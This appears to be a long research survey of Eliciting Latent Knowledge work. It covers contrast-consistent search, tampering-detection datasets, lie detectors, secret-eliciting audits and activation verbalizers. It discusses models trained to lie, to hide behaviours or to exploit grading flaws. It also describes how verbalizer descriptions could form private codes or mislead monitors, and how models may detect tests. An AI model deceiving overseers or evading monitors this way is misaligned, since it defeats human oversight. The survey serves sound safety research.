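Burns and colleagues published an early method of this kind in December 2022. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in a language model's activations that behaves like truth, without using any statements that people have labelled true or false. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe the steps:

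1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference between the two words themselves.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to give each version a probability of being true.

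If p₁ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p₂ the probability for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that answers 50% to everything. A probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right, so the experimenter has to decide separately which end of the scale means "true". On ten datasets, CCS did better than asking the model directly.

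A breaker would ask what else has such a low loss. Farquhar, Varma, Kenton, Gasteiger, Mikulik and Shah, working at Google DeepMind, showed a year later that any yes-or-no feature does. Suppose each prompt mentions a character who has an opinion on the question, and the probe reports that opinion. When the character thinks the answer is yes, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so the loss is

(1 + 0 − 1)² + min(1, 0)² = 0

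It is also zero when the character thinks the answer is no. The probe gets a perfect score while ignoring the truth.

Like one of ARC's counterexamples, this argument shows only that a bad probe is possible. Farquhar and colleagues also trained real probes and found that the problem occurs in practice. When the prompts contained a character's opinion or irrelevant extra words, CCS could easily learn to detect those instead of correctness.

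### Errors on cue and a vault in Python

Mallen and colleagues (2023) created a known gap between a model's knowledge and its answers. They fine-tuned "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), which summarises the work, probes on the middle layers could often recover the knowledge regardless of the model's final answer.

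This is encouraging for the builder, since a simple probe was enough to find the truth. But the fine-tuning had only trained the model to make errors when it already represented the right answers, probably in concepts close to human ones. Answers represented in alien concepts, as in ARC's hard case, could be much harder to find.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built datasets based on the vault story in 2023. In one, each example is a short Python program that starts with a diamond in a list called the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three measurements then check the contents of the list.

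| Example | What the code does | Diamond | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | The robber empties the vault | Gone | All negative |
| Real positive | The protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes only that | Safe | All positive |
| Fake positive | The protector adds a hard rock and rewrites two of the checks, and the robber takes the diamond | Gone | All positive |

The researchers first trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn each predictor into a detector that could tell fake positives from real ones. For training, they had a trusted set of examples known to contain no tampering and an untrusted set that included the measurements but not the true outcomes.

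Their most successful method used examples of failed tampering. If two measurements are positive and one is negative, something has probably interfered with them. They trained a probe to distinguish such examples from the trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that makes all three measurements falsely positive.

ARC had already rejected a similar idea because some plans fail when changed slightly. In Redwood's experiments, the method was the best on most of the four datasets but did worse than the simplest baselines on one. No method performed nearly as well as a detector trained on the right answers. The researchers concluded that the probe was likely to be useful in practice but not robust.

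Both verdicts can be right, because ARC asked whether the method could fail and Redwood asked how often it did. Redwood's test was also mild in that the researchers generated the tampering in advance, so no AI had searched for tampering that the detector would miss.

### Features that are easier to find than truth

Later methods that aren't given labels require more than a pair of opposite answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task where language models far outperform people, five annotators were right about 60% of the time. The algorithm reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels.

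The algorithm fails when the concept it is meant to elicit isn't already natural to the model. In a test designed to be impossible, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, so the algorithm couldn't discover it.

Truth is a more natural concept than a fondness for the sun, but other concepts may be even more natural. Canavan and colleagues took mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. They tested CCS and several other methods, including the strategy from the SmartVault example. For that strategy, they trained a probe on the easy task of judging which of two numbers is larger and hoped it would carry over to harder questions.

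When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think that a person's agreement is a more prominent feature to the model than punctuation or grammar.

In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. The only exceptions were some methods that combined many probes. This gives a little support to ARC's fallback plan of training many different reporters, but combining probes didn't reliably help on the other tests.

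The same study tested two further problems a reporter would face. Tampering should be rare in training, so Canavan and colleagues trained methods on sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested whether they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. Random guessing would rank half of all pairs correctly. Only the probe trained on comparing numbers exceeded 75%. It ranked 87% of pairs correctly with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

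The other problem is how to recognise a question without a clear answer. ARC avoided this by restricting ELK to straightforward questions. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with statements of political values and found that the methods were about equally confident on both.

### Facts that a model has learned to conceal

All these methods look for truth in general. Other researchers give a model one particular secret and then try to extract it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduces three families of such models. Some know a secret word or the user's gender and use that knowledge, but deny having it when asked. The study compares techniques that only question the model with techniques that also look inside it, and both kinds can help an auditor uncover the secret.

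A possible objection is that the researchers put the secret there themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids this by using Qwen3, a family of Chinese language models that have correct knowledge about politically sensitive topics but whose training taught them to conceal it. Three techniques were best at bringing out the facts:

- writing the beginning of the model's answer for it
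- showing it a few examples of candid answers first
- fine-tuning it to be honest

The best techniques also worked on much larger open models. Lie detection was fairly easy here, since a language model that simply classified the answers came close to the best possible result. But people could check which techniques had worked because they already know the facts that Qwen3 conceals. An owner who doesn't know whether the diamond is there couldn't do this.

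A model's hidden behaviour may be harder to extract than a hidden fact. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, on many models with known hidden behaviours, so that a model with the adapter describes its own behaviour in words. The paper then applies the adapter to AuditBench, a collection of 56 other models trained to hide a worrying behaviour. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour at least some of the time.

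*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applied the same technique to eight versions of another model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one control with none. Their rates of reporting a behaviour ranged from zero to 100%. The adapter worked well on models that resembled those it was trained on, which is a problem for anyone using it on a model whose hidden behaviour they can't guess.

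### Lie detectors on models that know better

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute raise a doubt about much of this work. A model lies only if it says something false while believing otherwise. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence without any belief about the sky. In either case, a lie detector would be right not to flag the sentence. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models with hidden behaviours and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

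They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A typical model reasons that it knows the user is female, then tells the user it does not know. The researchers discarded answers whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 behaved as the belief predicts in 78% of such cases, compared with 49% for a comparable earlier model trained to believe that the user is male.

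The study also includes an easier test in which a prompt tells the model to lie about trivia it knows. The table gives the median accuracy of three detectors, with truthful and lying answers weighted equally, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | What it reads | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
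| Unrelated questions | Chances of "yes" and "no" on 50 irrelevant questions | 85% | 50% |

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning as well as the answer, scored 82% on the trained liars. This score overstates the detector's ability, because the researchers had kept only lies that are visible in the reasoning.

To find out why the scores fell, the researchers gave an ordinary model the instructions that described the gender secret. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 85% on it, so fine-tuning probably made those lies harder to detect. The other two did badly even without fine-tuning, which suggests they didn't work on this kind of lie at all.

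Cooney and colleagues consider a weak hope for lie detectors plausible, that they will be one useful tool among many. They think the strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, is far out of reach. ARC needs something like the strong hope to hold, and under harder conditions than these experiments tested, because nobody trained these 13 models to defeat the detectors.

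The study also exposes a circularity, because researchers can prove that a model is lying only by establishing what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore build test cases only from lies that somebody can detect in some way, whereas ARC's breaker can describe a model whose knowledge leaves no sign that people could recognise.

### Models that put activations into words

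The experiments closest to the contest entries come from Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models. A verbalizer receives one activation h from the model under study and describes it in English. A reconstructor sees only this description and has to produce the original activation. If ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the pair's score is

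1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

Many of the winning contest entries also rewarded a reporter for helping a second AI. ARC's first counterexample to these entries was steganography. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could likewise develop a private code.

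Anthropic's results partly confirm this. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers avoided the problem by first training both models on ordinary summaries written by another language model. They then looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the plain meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think enough further training would probably produce a code.

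*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a verbalizer's descriptions can mislead readers even when the reconstruction score is high. If the verbalizer swaps the words "safe" and "stolen" everywhere, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstruction, the score doesn't change, but a person who reads the description will believe the opposite of the truth.

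Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions help a reader distinguish true accounts of a conversation from false ones. The reader ranked each true account against fluent false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A score of 0% means the reader did no better than with descriptions of the wrong conversations, and 100% is a perfect ranking. A language model that read the right descriptions scored 12% for one system and about 25% for another, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at helping the reader identify true accounts.

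Denamganaï found signs of a private code in only one of the two systems, but both did badly, so a private code doesn't explain this failure. Training doesn't require the verbalizer to rule out a false account that is close to the true one, so it can score well with a description that gets the theme right and the details wrong. This is consistent with Anthropic's own checks, in which the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate. That rate stayed about the same throughout training, though general claims were true more often than specific ones.

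The verbalizer's descriptions can still be useful to an auditor. Anthropic had a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in how AI systems are graded, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model with various tools. When it had access to the descriptions, the agent could find the hidden motive without seeing any of the training data that produced it, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, the verbalizer had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its parameters already contained the secret somewhere.

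Several contest winners had by then moved to this kind of work. Sam Marks co-wrote the Anthropic study and led the project that built the model with the hidden motive. Adam Jermyn and Hoagy Cunningham also worked on that project.

The descriptions also suggest that models often suspect a test without saying so. For 10 of 16 standard evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had a description that mentioned being tested, and in 7 of these 10 the model never said so itself. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%. Nobody can check these beliefs directly, but the rate generally fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as it should if the descriptions reflect real suspicions.

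**Asking about an activation.** An activation oracle is a model that reads activations and answers specific questions about them, whereas a verbalizer produces a description without being asked a specific question. This makes the oracle more like ARC's reporter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains them on about a million examples with known answers. Their usual drawback is vagueness. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In Denamganaï's experiment, a reader given the oracle's answer instead of the description scored 19%.

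**Knowledge the model can't state.** The newest results, from November 2026, come closest to showing that such a system can recover latent knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B to infer three things from a text: the age group of a blogger, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better when it was given descriptions of its own activations in place of the text. Its activations evidently contained clues that it couldn't use when asked directly.

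This test doesn't carry over to much stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 infers far more from the text alone, which leaves little for the descriptions to add. To build a new test for a stronger model, researchers need to find something that the model represents but can't report, and that they can check.

Bazzani and Mossing also made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. After the first 100 steps of training on reconstruction, the descriptions revealed less about the historical period of a text and the methods behind a mathematical answer, even though the reconstructions kept improving. A reward for helping a second AI thus favoured honest information at first but less so later, without any deliberate deception.

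### The paper game and experiments side by side

| | Builder-breaker game | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration | About an hour for an idea and its counterexample, once a researcher knows the problem | From 10 hours on one processor to days on many, plus months of design and writing |
| What counts as a failure | One consistent possible world, however unlikely | A poor score on a chosen test, compared with guessing or with training on the right answers |
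| Whether a result carries over to stronger models | A strategy with no counterexample should, by design | Unknown until someone repeats the test |
| Who can check it | Anyone who can follow the argument, though ARC decided contest entries | Anyone with the code, the data and access to the model |
| How the breaker is published | In ARC's posts and in comments, often without a name | In a paper with named authors |

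Training an activation oracle on Qwen3-8B takes 10 hours on a single H100, a processor for AI work. Anthropic's main training of a verbalizer and reconstructor, based on a model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 processor-hours. Writing the idea up usually takes longer than the computing. A year passed between CCS and its refutation. A breaker who had seen the loss function could have found the proof in an afternoon, but learning that real probes also detect a character's opinion instead of the model's knowledge would have taken much longer.

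Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on the more capable models, which is the opposite of what ARC fears. But these models had been told to lie, and the scores for trained lies came from only two closely related models. The trend may not hold when a model has its own reasons to lie.

One advantage of experiments is that other people can find concrete mistakes in them. An earlier study had reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the study, found an error in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. P's dispute with ARC over a contest entry involved no calculation that others could repeat in this way. But outsiders can't rerun every experiment. Anthropic's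 researchers admit that one of their demonstrations on Claude doesn't seem to work through the public version of the model.

Publishing a counterexample in a paper gives its author credit and lets others build on it. Rohin Shah has been a breaker both for ARC and in academic research. Readers of ARC's post on hypothetical sensors can't tell which counterexample was Shah's. But Shah is a named co-author of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues that refuted CCS, and later researchers cite it whenever they test a similar method. Canavan and colleagues used its central example, the character with an opinion, to test methods developed after the paper was written.

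### Whether trained reporters become human simulators

An experiment can confirm one of ARC's counterexamples much more easily than it can rule one out, because a single network that behaves as the breaker described is enough for confirmation. Finding a hundred networks that don't behave that way would show only that the problem is uncommon so far, and the breaker never claimed it was common. Ruling out a counterexample would require a theoretical argument that the breaker's world is impossible.

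By this standard, experiments have confirmed weak versions of two of the breaker's ideas. CCS shows that a plausible consistency check can select for something other than truth. The garbled text at Anthropic shows that a reporter rewarded for helping a second AI can drift from plain language. Neither result depended on an extreme assumption about the world. None of the experiments has eliminated a counterexample.

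The evidence on the human simulator, the most important case, is indirect. A proper test would train a reporter only on questions that people answer correctly, then ask it about situations where people are confidently wrong and the predictor is right. Friedl and colleagues' theorem implies that perfect scores in the first stage don't determine how the reporter will behave in the second.

Redwood's datasets have roughly this form. The three measurements take the place of the person, and a detector trained only on the trusted examples is a reporter that can answer one question. If it had learned to predict the measurements, it would treat every fake positive as a real one. Detectors trained this way did perform much worse than those trained on the right answers, but a low score could also mean that the detector had not properly learned either to predict the measurements or to report the truth.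 Predicting three measurements also doesn't require modeling human reasoning, so a reporter that does this is far simpler than the human simulator ARC describes.

Canavan and colleagues found that probes trained on number comparisons, or without any labels, partly followed the opinion of a character in the prompt. This comes closer to ARC's human simulator, but the prompt stated the opinion outright, while the simulator has to work out from the footage what someone would believe. No experiment here shows a reporter learning to do that.

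In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy similar to the numbered judges in some contest entries. ARC had rejected the numbered judges because a reporter might behave badly when it saw an unfamiliar number.

In the experiment, a language model had to say whether a user had added two digits correctly. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point. Endorsing it earned s points, where s, the suggestibility of an imaginary evaluator, varied between 0.5 and 1.5. Some models saw the evaluator's suggestibility in the prompt during training. Afterwards, Harris and colleagues told them that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a value they had never seen.

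| Model | Wrong sums endorsed |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.4% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% |
| Trained with labels in random order | 47.6% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% |

On average, the labels more than halved the rate of false agreement, so these models mostly extrapolated as the entrants had hoped. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, but in the other three it agreed about as often as before.

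The table also shows that the model endorsed nearly half of the wrong sums before any of this training, so the flawed rewards didn't create the fault. The results can't show whether rewarding agreement turns an honest reporter into a human simulator. In a companion experiment, Harris and colleagues started with a model that behaved well. After they trained it on articles with a known political slant, its rate of even-handed answers fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. When they labelled each slant in training and then asked for an unbiased article, the rate was 64.8%, a recovery of a little under half of the loss.

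The arithmetic test also requires much less extrapolation than the case ARC worried about. Whenever s was below 1 in training, honesty scored higher than agreement, so the model had already seen evaluators who preferred the truth. The evaluator in the final test was only a stricter version of them. In the contest's version, every judge in the training data can miss some kinds of tampering, and the reporter has to extrapolate to a judge who misses none.

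## Where the method led ARC after the contest

When ARC published its report on ELK in December 2021, it hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. In March 2022, ARC told a reader of the contest results that it was on track. After about nine months of work, its researchers had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but hadn't found any core obstruction. ARC put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at maybe one in three. It didn't expect to relax the problem until a counterexample showed a fundamental reason why it was impossible, or a long time had passed without tangible progress.

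Another reader thought this was a mistake. Many different models fit the same data, so the reader expected any solution to exploit some particular structure, which a strategy can't do if it has to work for every model.

By the end of 2022, ARC had neither a solution nor a counterexample of that kind. It had reformulated the problem and found a specific way the new version might be impossible. That is some progress towards understanding the difficulty, but the forecast was too vague to score, and "on track" seems too optimistic in hindsight. By 2024, ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in its ELK report.

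### Looking for the normal reason

The regularizers in the report and the contest were all attempts to make training prefer the direct translator to the human simulator. In late 2022, ARC set out a plan that doesn't require this choice, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*:

1. Collect situations in which the camera shows a diamond and the diamond is really there.
2. Find an explanation π, based on the predictor's parameters, of why it forecasts this picture so consistently.
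3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new situation, check whether π still accounts for the forecast, and flag the situation if it doesn't.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, even if they seem perfectly ordinary. If f(x) measures how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in situation x, and E[f] is the average over the training data, the method asks how much of

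f(x*) − E[f]

in a new situation x* comes from the same causes that made f vary in training.

Suppose the predictor simulates physics. The diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same even though the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the normal explanation fails.

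The normal explanation for the diamond appearing on camera fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms in an untouched diamond stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the robber caused an enormous disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement. ARC suggests that we can define the diamond as not stolen if it still appears on camera for the normal reason.

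This plan avoids some of the old counterexamples. The explanation doesn't have to use human concepts, so an ontology mismatch matters less. But the owner learns less than they would from a direct translator, because a flag means only that something is different, which might be a theft or a harmless novelty.

The plan also needs a definition of "explanation", which ARC didn't have. Requiring a proof would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove from a complex predictor's parameters that diamonds tend to stay where they are. ARC wanted a formal version of the heuristic arguments that mathematicians use when they can't prove something, such as treating two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. Formalizing these arguments took up about a third of ARC's research by late 2022, and using such explanations to detect anomalies took up another third. ARC also had to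 find explanations for real models, and thought there was a good chance this would be impossible.

ARC was more interested in experiments than before, although its own work was still mostly theoretical. One proposed test uses a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The defender has to recognise inputs that contain the trigger. The test is made harder by requiring the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. This is very similar to a round between builder and breaker, but anyone can check who won by running the model.

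Another test takes place in the Game of Life. Two sensors are 50 cells apart both horizontally and vertically. In the training data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. ARC expected that simply training a reporter would work here, because simulating a person would be no easier than answering honestly. It was more interested in whether a method based on explanations would work, since such a method might carry over to harder cases.

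### The Fermat test

Mechanistic anomaly detection fails if a model can make the same prediction for two different reasons that nobody can efficiently tell apart. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC gives the best example it could find, which comes from number theory.

The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a large number n is prime. Pick a random whole number a smaller than n and check whether

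aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. Nearly all other numbers fail, at least after a second try with a different a. But a few, known as Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17.

A number n without repeated prime factors passes for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. This is always true of a prime, whose only prime factor is n itself. For 561, the values of p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So 561 passes by coincidence, much as a faked picture can look like a picture of a real diamond.

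Such coincidences are rare, but a search can find them. Suppose someone asks an AI for a number larger than 3 that is a multiple of 3 and passes the test for every a. No prime qualifies, and the smallest composite number that does is 561. Likewise, an AI that searches for plans leading to a reassuring picture may choose tampering if very few honest plans meet its other requirements.

Mathematicians do have efficient ways to tell 561 from a prime. The Rabin–Miller test relies on the fact that if n is prime, only 1 and −1 give 1 when squared (mod n). With a = 2 and n = 561:

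- 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1.
- Halving the exponent gives 2²⁸⁰, which also leaves 1.
- Halving it again gives 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves 67.

Squaring 67 gives 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1. So 67 is an extra square root of 1, and 561 can't be prime.

Primality is therefore a warning for ARC's plan rather than a counterexample, because people knew the Fermat test for centuries before they found tests like this one in the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to get from one to the other. Gradient descent might similarly learn a predictor that works like the Fermat test without giving anyone a way to find the better test. A builder could answer this by showing how to describe the better test as a small change to the weaker one, for instance by marking which parts to randomize. Finding the better test might then be no harder than finding the weaker one.

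ARC didn't know of any function with two clearly different mechanisms and no known efficient way to distinguish them. But it gave only about a 20% chance that a formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Such a statement would have consequences for number theory, physics and neural networks, and ARC had never seen anything like it. The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence as long as nobody can say precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct.

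A genuine counterexample would defeat much more than anomaly detection. Contest entrants tried to give honest answers a lower loss than dishonest ones, but neither this nor studying the model's internals would help if no efficient procedure could produce the honest answers.

In that situation, the predictor arguably doesn't know whether the diamond is there, so someone might say that the problem falls outside ELK. ARC was reluctant to accept this excuse, because the AI could still disempower people, and because a concept as vague as "knowledge" could be used to dismiss almost any failure. It suggested three other approaches:

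- Make the sensors so good that fooling them is harder than doing the task.
- Make the sensors good enough that no one can fool them by accident, and argue that an AI deliberately trying to fool them can tell that it is doing so.
- Define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, design a method that works whenever it does, and check that it does.

The suggestion about better sensors goes back to something the SmartVault's designers had hoped not to rely on. ARC found it frightening to imagine a world in which the most capable AI systems all tend to tamper and only strong defences stop them.

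### Objections to the new plan

The search for explanations rests on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, which is roughly that any sufficiently surprising behaviour has a reason. For example, if a random circuit that rearranges the possible strings of N bits behaves like a random rearrangement, the chance that it leaves every string unchanged is 1 in (2ᴺ)!, or 1 in 40,320 for three bits. If a large circuit did this, ARC would expect someone to be able to point to a structural reason. To refute the principle, a breaker would need to find a case where no such reason exists.

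Researchers outside ARC have also worked on the no-coincidence principle. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a type of neural network as a setting for ARC's formal version of the principle, because the network's outputs are nearly independent of each other.

Experiments had a supporting role and didn't always favour ARC's approach. By 2024, ARC had tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. A method inspired by its work on explanations did better than running the models on random inputs, but no better than red-teaming, or deliberately searching for inputs that cause such outputs. ARC kept its approach despite this result because it knew of theoretical cases where red-teaming fails.

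The most detailed criticism came from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. ARC recommended his three posts to readers of its blog.

The main worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) is about facts that a model has learned from data but that have no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama". The full explanation involves the 2008 election and the history before it, but the model has only learned that the words go together. ARC's method would have to accept this as a brute fact, but it must not accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" in the same way, because that behavior may be deceptive.

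ARC had hoped it could avoid drawing a strict line if it trained the explanation with a limited budget and rewarded it for covering what matters. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a reward. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An explanation that included gravity would seem better, so the search might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the deception.

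Explanations that rely on someone's goals raise another difficulty. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock it. Such explanations are unavoidable in a world full of agents. But "the vault's AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains a genuine image and a faked one equally well.

An ARC researcher replied that the best reason to continue was a more limited goal, a framework for heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this would need a way to handle facts learned from data. After talking to others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, but still thought it would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

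In 2026, someone who had just returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, wrote a longer reply. By then, ARC held that everything about a purely computational system has an explanation, including how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances of winning. It held that only facts about outside data can be brute facts, and that the method should prefer simple brute facts. For example, "Obama follows Barack" takes few parameters to state, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

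The reply also removed the need to decide in advance what deserves an explanation. ARC now imagines a family of estimators

Gₘ(X | π)

where X is the quantity to estimate, m is the amount of computation available, and π is a single explanation of the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters, π might also have about a trillion. It describes the structure the model has learned, while unimportant details are left for the estimator to work out using m.

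The reply to Matolcsi contains a clearer and bolder conjecture, but no result yet. Its writer admits that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi thanked the writer for the update but no longer followed the research closely enough to respond in detail.

### Beating random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a measurable goal. It now tries to outperform random sampling at understanding a network's outputs, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run the network on many random inputs. ARC wants to calculate the average from the network's parameters instead, at least as accurately with the same amount of computation. It conjectures that this is possible for every architecture, on average over networks with random parameters, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling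 principle.

Sampling is a poor way to look for rare catastrophes. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A capable model might also recognise the tests and behave differently on them. An estimate that ARC calls "mechanistic" does not assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour.

Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, illustrates the difference by asking for the average of a value assigned to each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). The value is +1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with a value of +1 and 480 with −1, so the values add up to 40.

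| Method | Assumption about the unchecked numbers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | They resemble the ones already checked | 40 / 1,000 = 0.04 |
| Mechanistic | They average zero unless there is a reason to think otherwise | 40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004 |

The mechanistic estimate is much better here because the true average is very close to zero. The estimate would be very inaccurate if the numbers had some hidden pattern, but ARC expects that there would then be an argument revealing the pattern, which someone could give to the estimator as advice.

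*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports ARC's main success so far. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network in which each layer combines the values from the layer before. ARC's algorithm estimates an MLP's average output without running the network, by working out the statistics of each layer from those of the previous one. For wide networks with random parameters, this is more accurate than sampling, in theory and in practice.

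Networks with random parameters haven't learned anything, so this is a long way from detecting deception. The method also breaks down as networks get deeper. For a trained network, the estimator would need advice about what the network has learned, and Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. Winer added that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

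The scrambling that defeated some contest entries could also hide what a finished network has learned. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's target in 2022, is now optional. Winer says that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

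### A contest scored by a computer

In May 2026, ARC opened a new contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants write an algorithm that receives the parameters of a random MLP and estimates its average outputs within a fixed budget of computation. AIcrowd calculates the score for each network roughly as

mean squared error × max(0.5, computation used / budget)

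and the lowest average wins. The main prizes therefore don't depend on anyone's judgment of whether a counterexample is new, unlike those for ELK. ARC described its previous prizes, which include the ELK contest and the matrix completion prizes, as either more educational or less central to its research.

ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but the best methods in the first phase of the White-Box Estimation Challenge were mostly variations of sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organizers then changed the networks from 256 units wide and 32 layers deep to 1,024 wide and 16 deep, to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

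This doesn't refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithms, not the best that entrants could find in a few weeks. But a success on the new networks will be weaker evidence than a success on the original ones, because ARC already knew that its methods do better on wide, shallow networks. The second phase closed on 17 October 2026. It had $100,000 in prizes, on top of the $50,000 for the first phase.

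### AI models as builders and breakers

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models and called this one of its reasons for holding the contest. The contest suits them because a model can propose a change, measure the score, and try again without a person judging each attempt. One entrant had language models do almost all the work, including the research, ideas and experiments. The write-up lists 69 rejected ideas, and the entrant thought this list might be more useful than the algorithm. Another entrant chose the directions and ran every experiment, while Claude wrote all the code.

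In these projects, the models both built algorithms and tried to break them. They weren't trying to refute the matching sampling principle, and a good score on random networks can't prove it. But ARC could use AI to prove its conjectures, as Lorell did for natural latents, if it can state them precisely enough.

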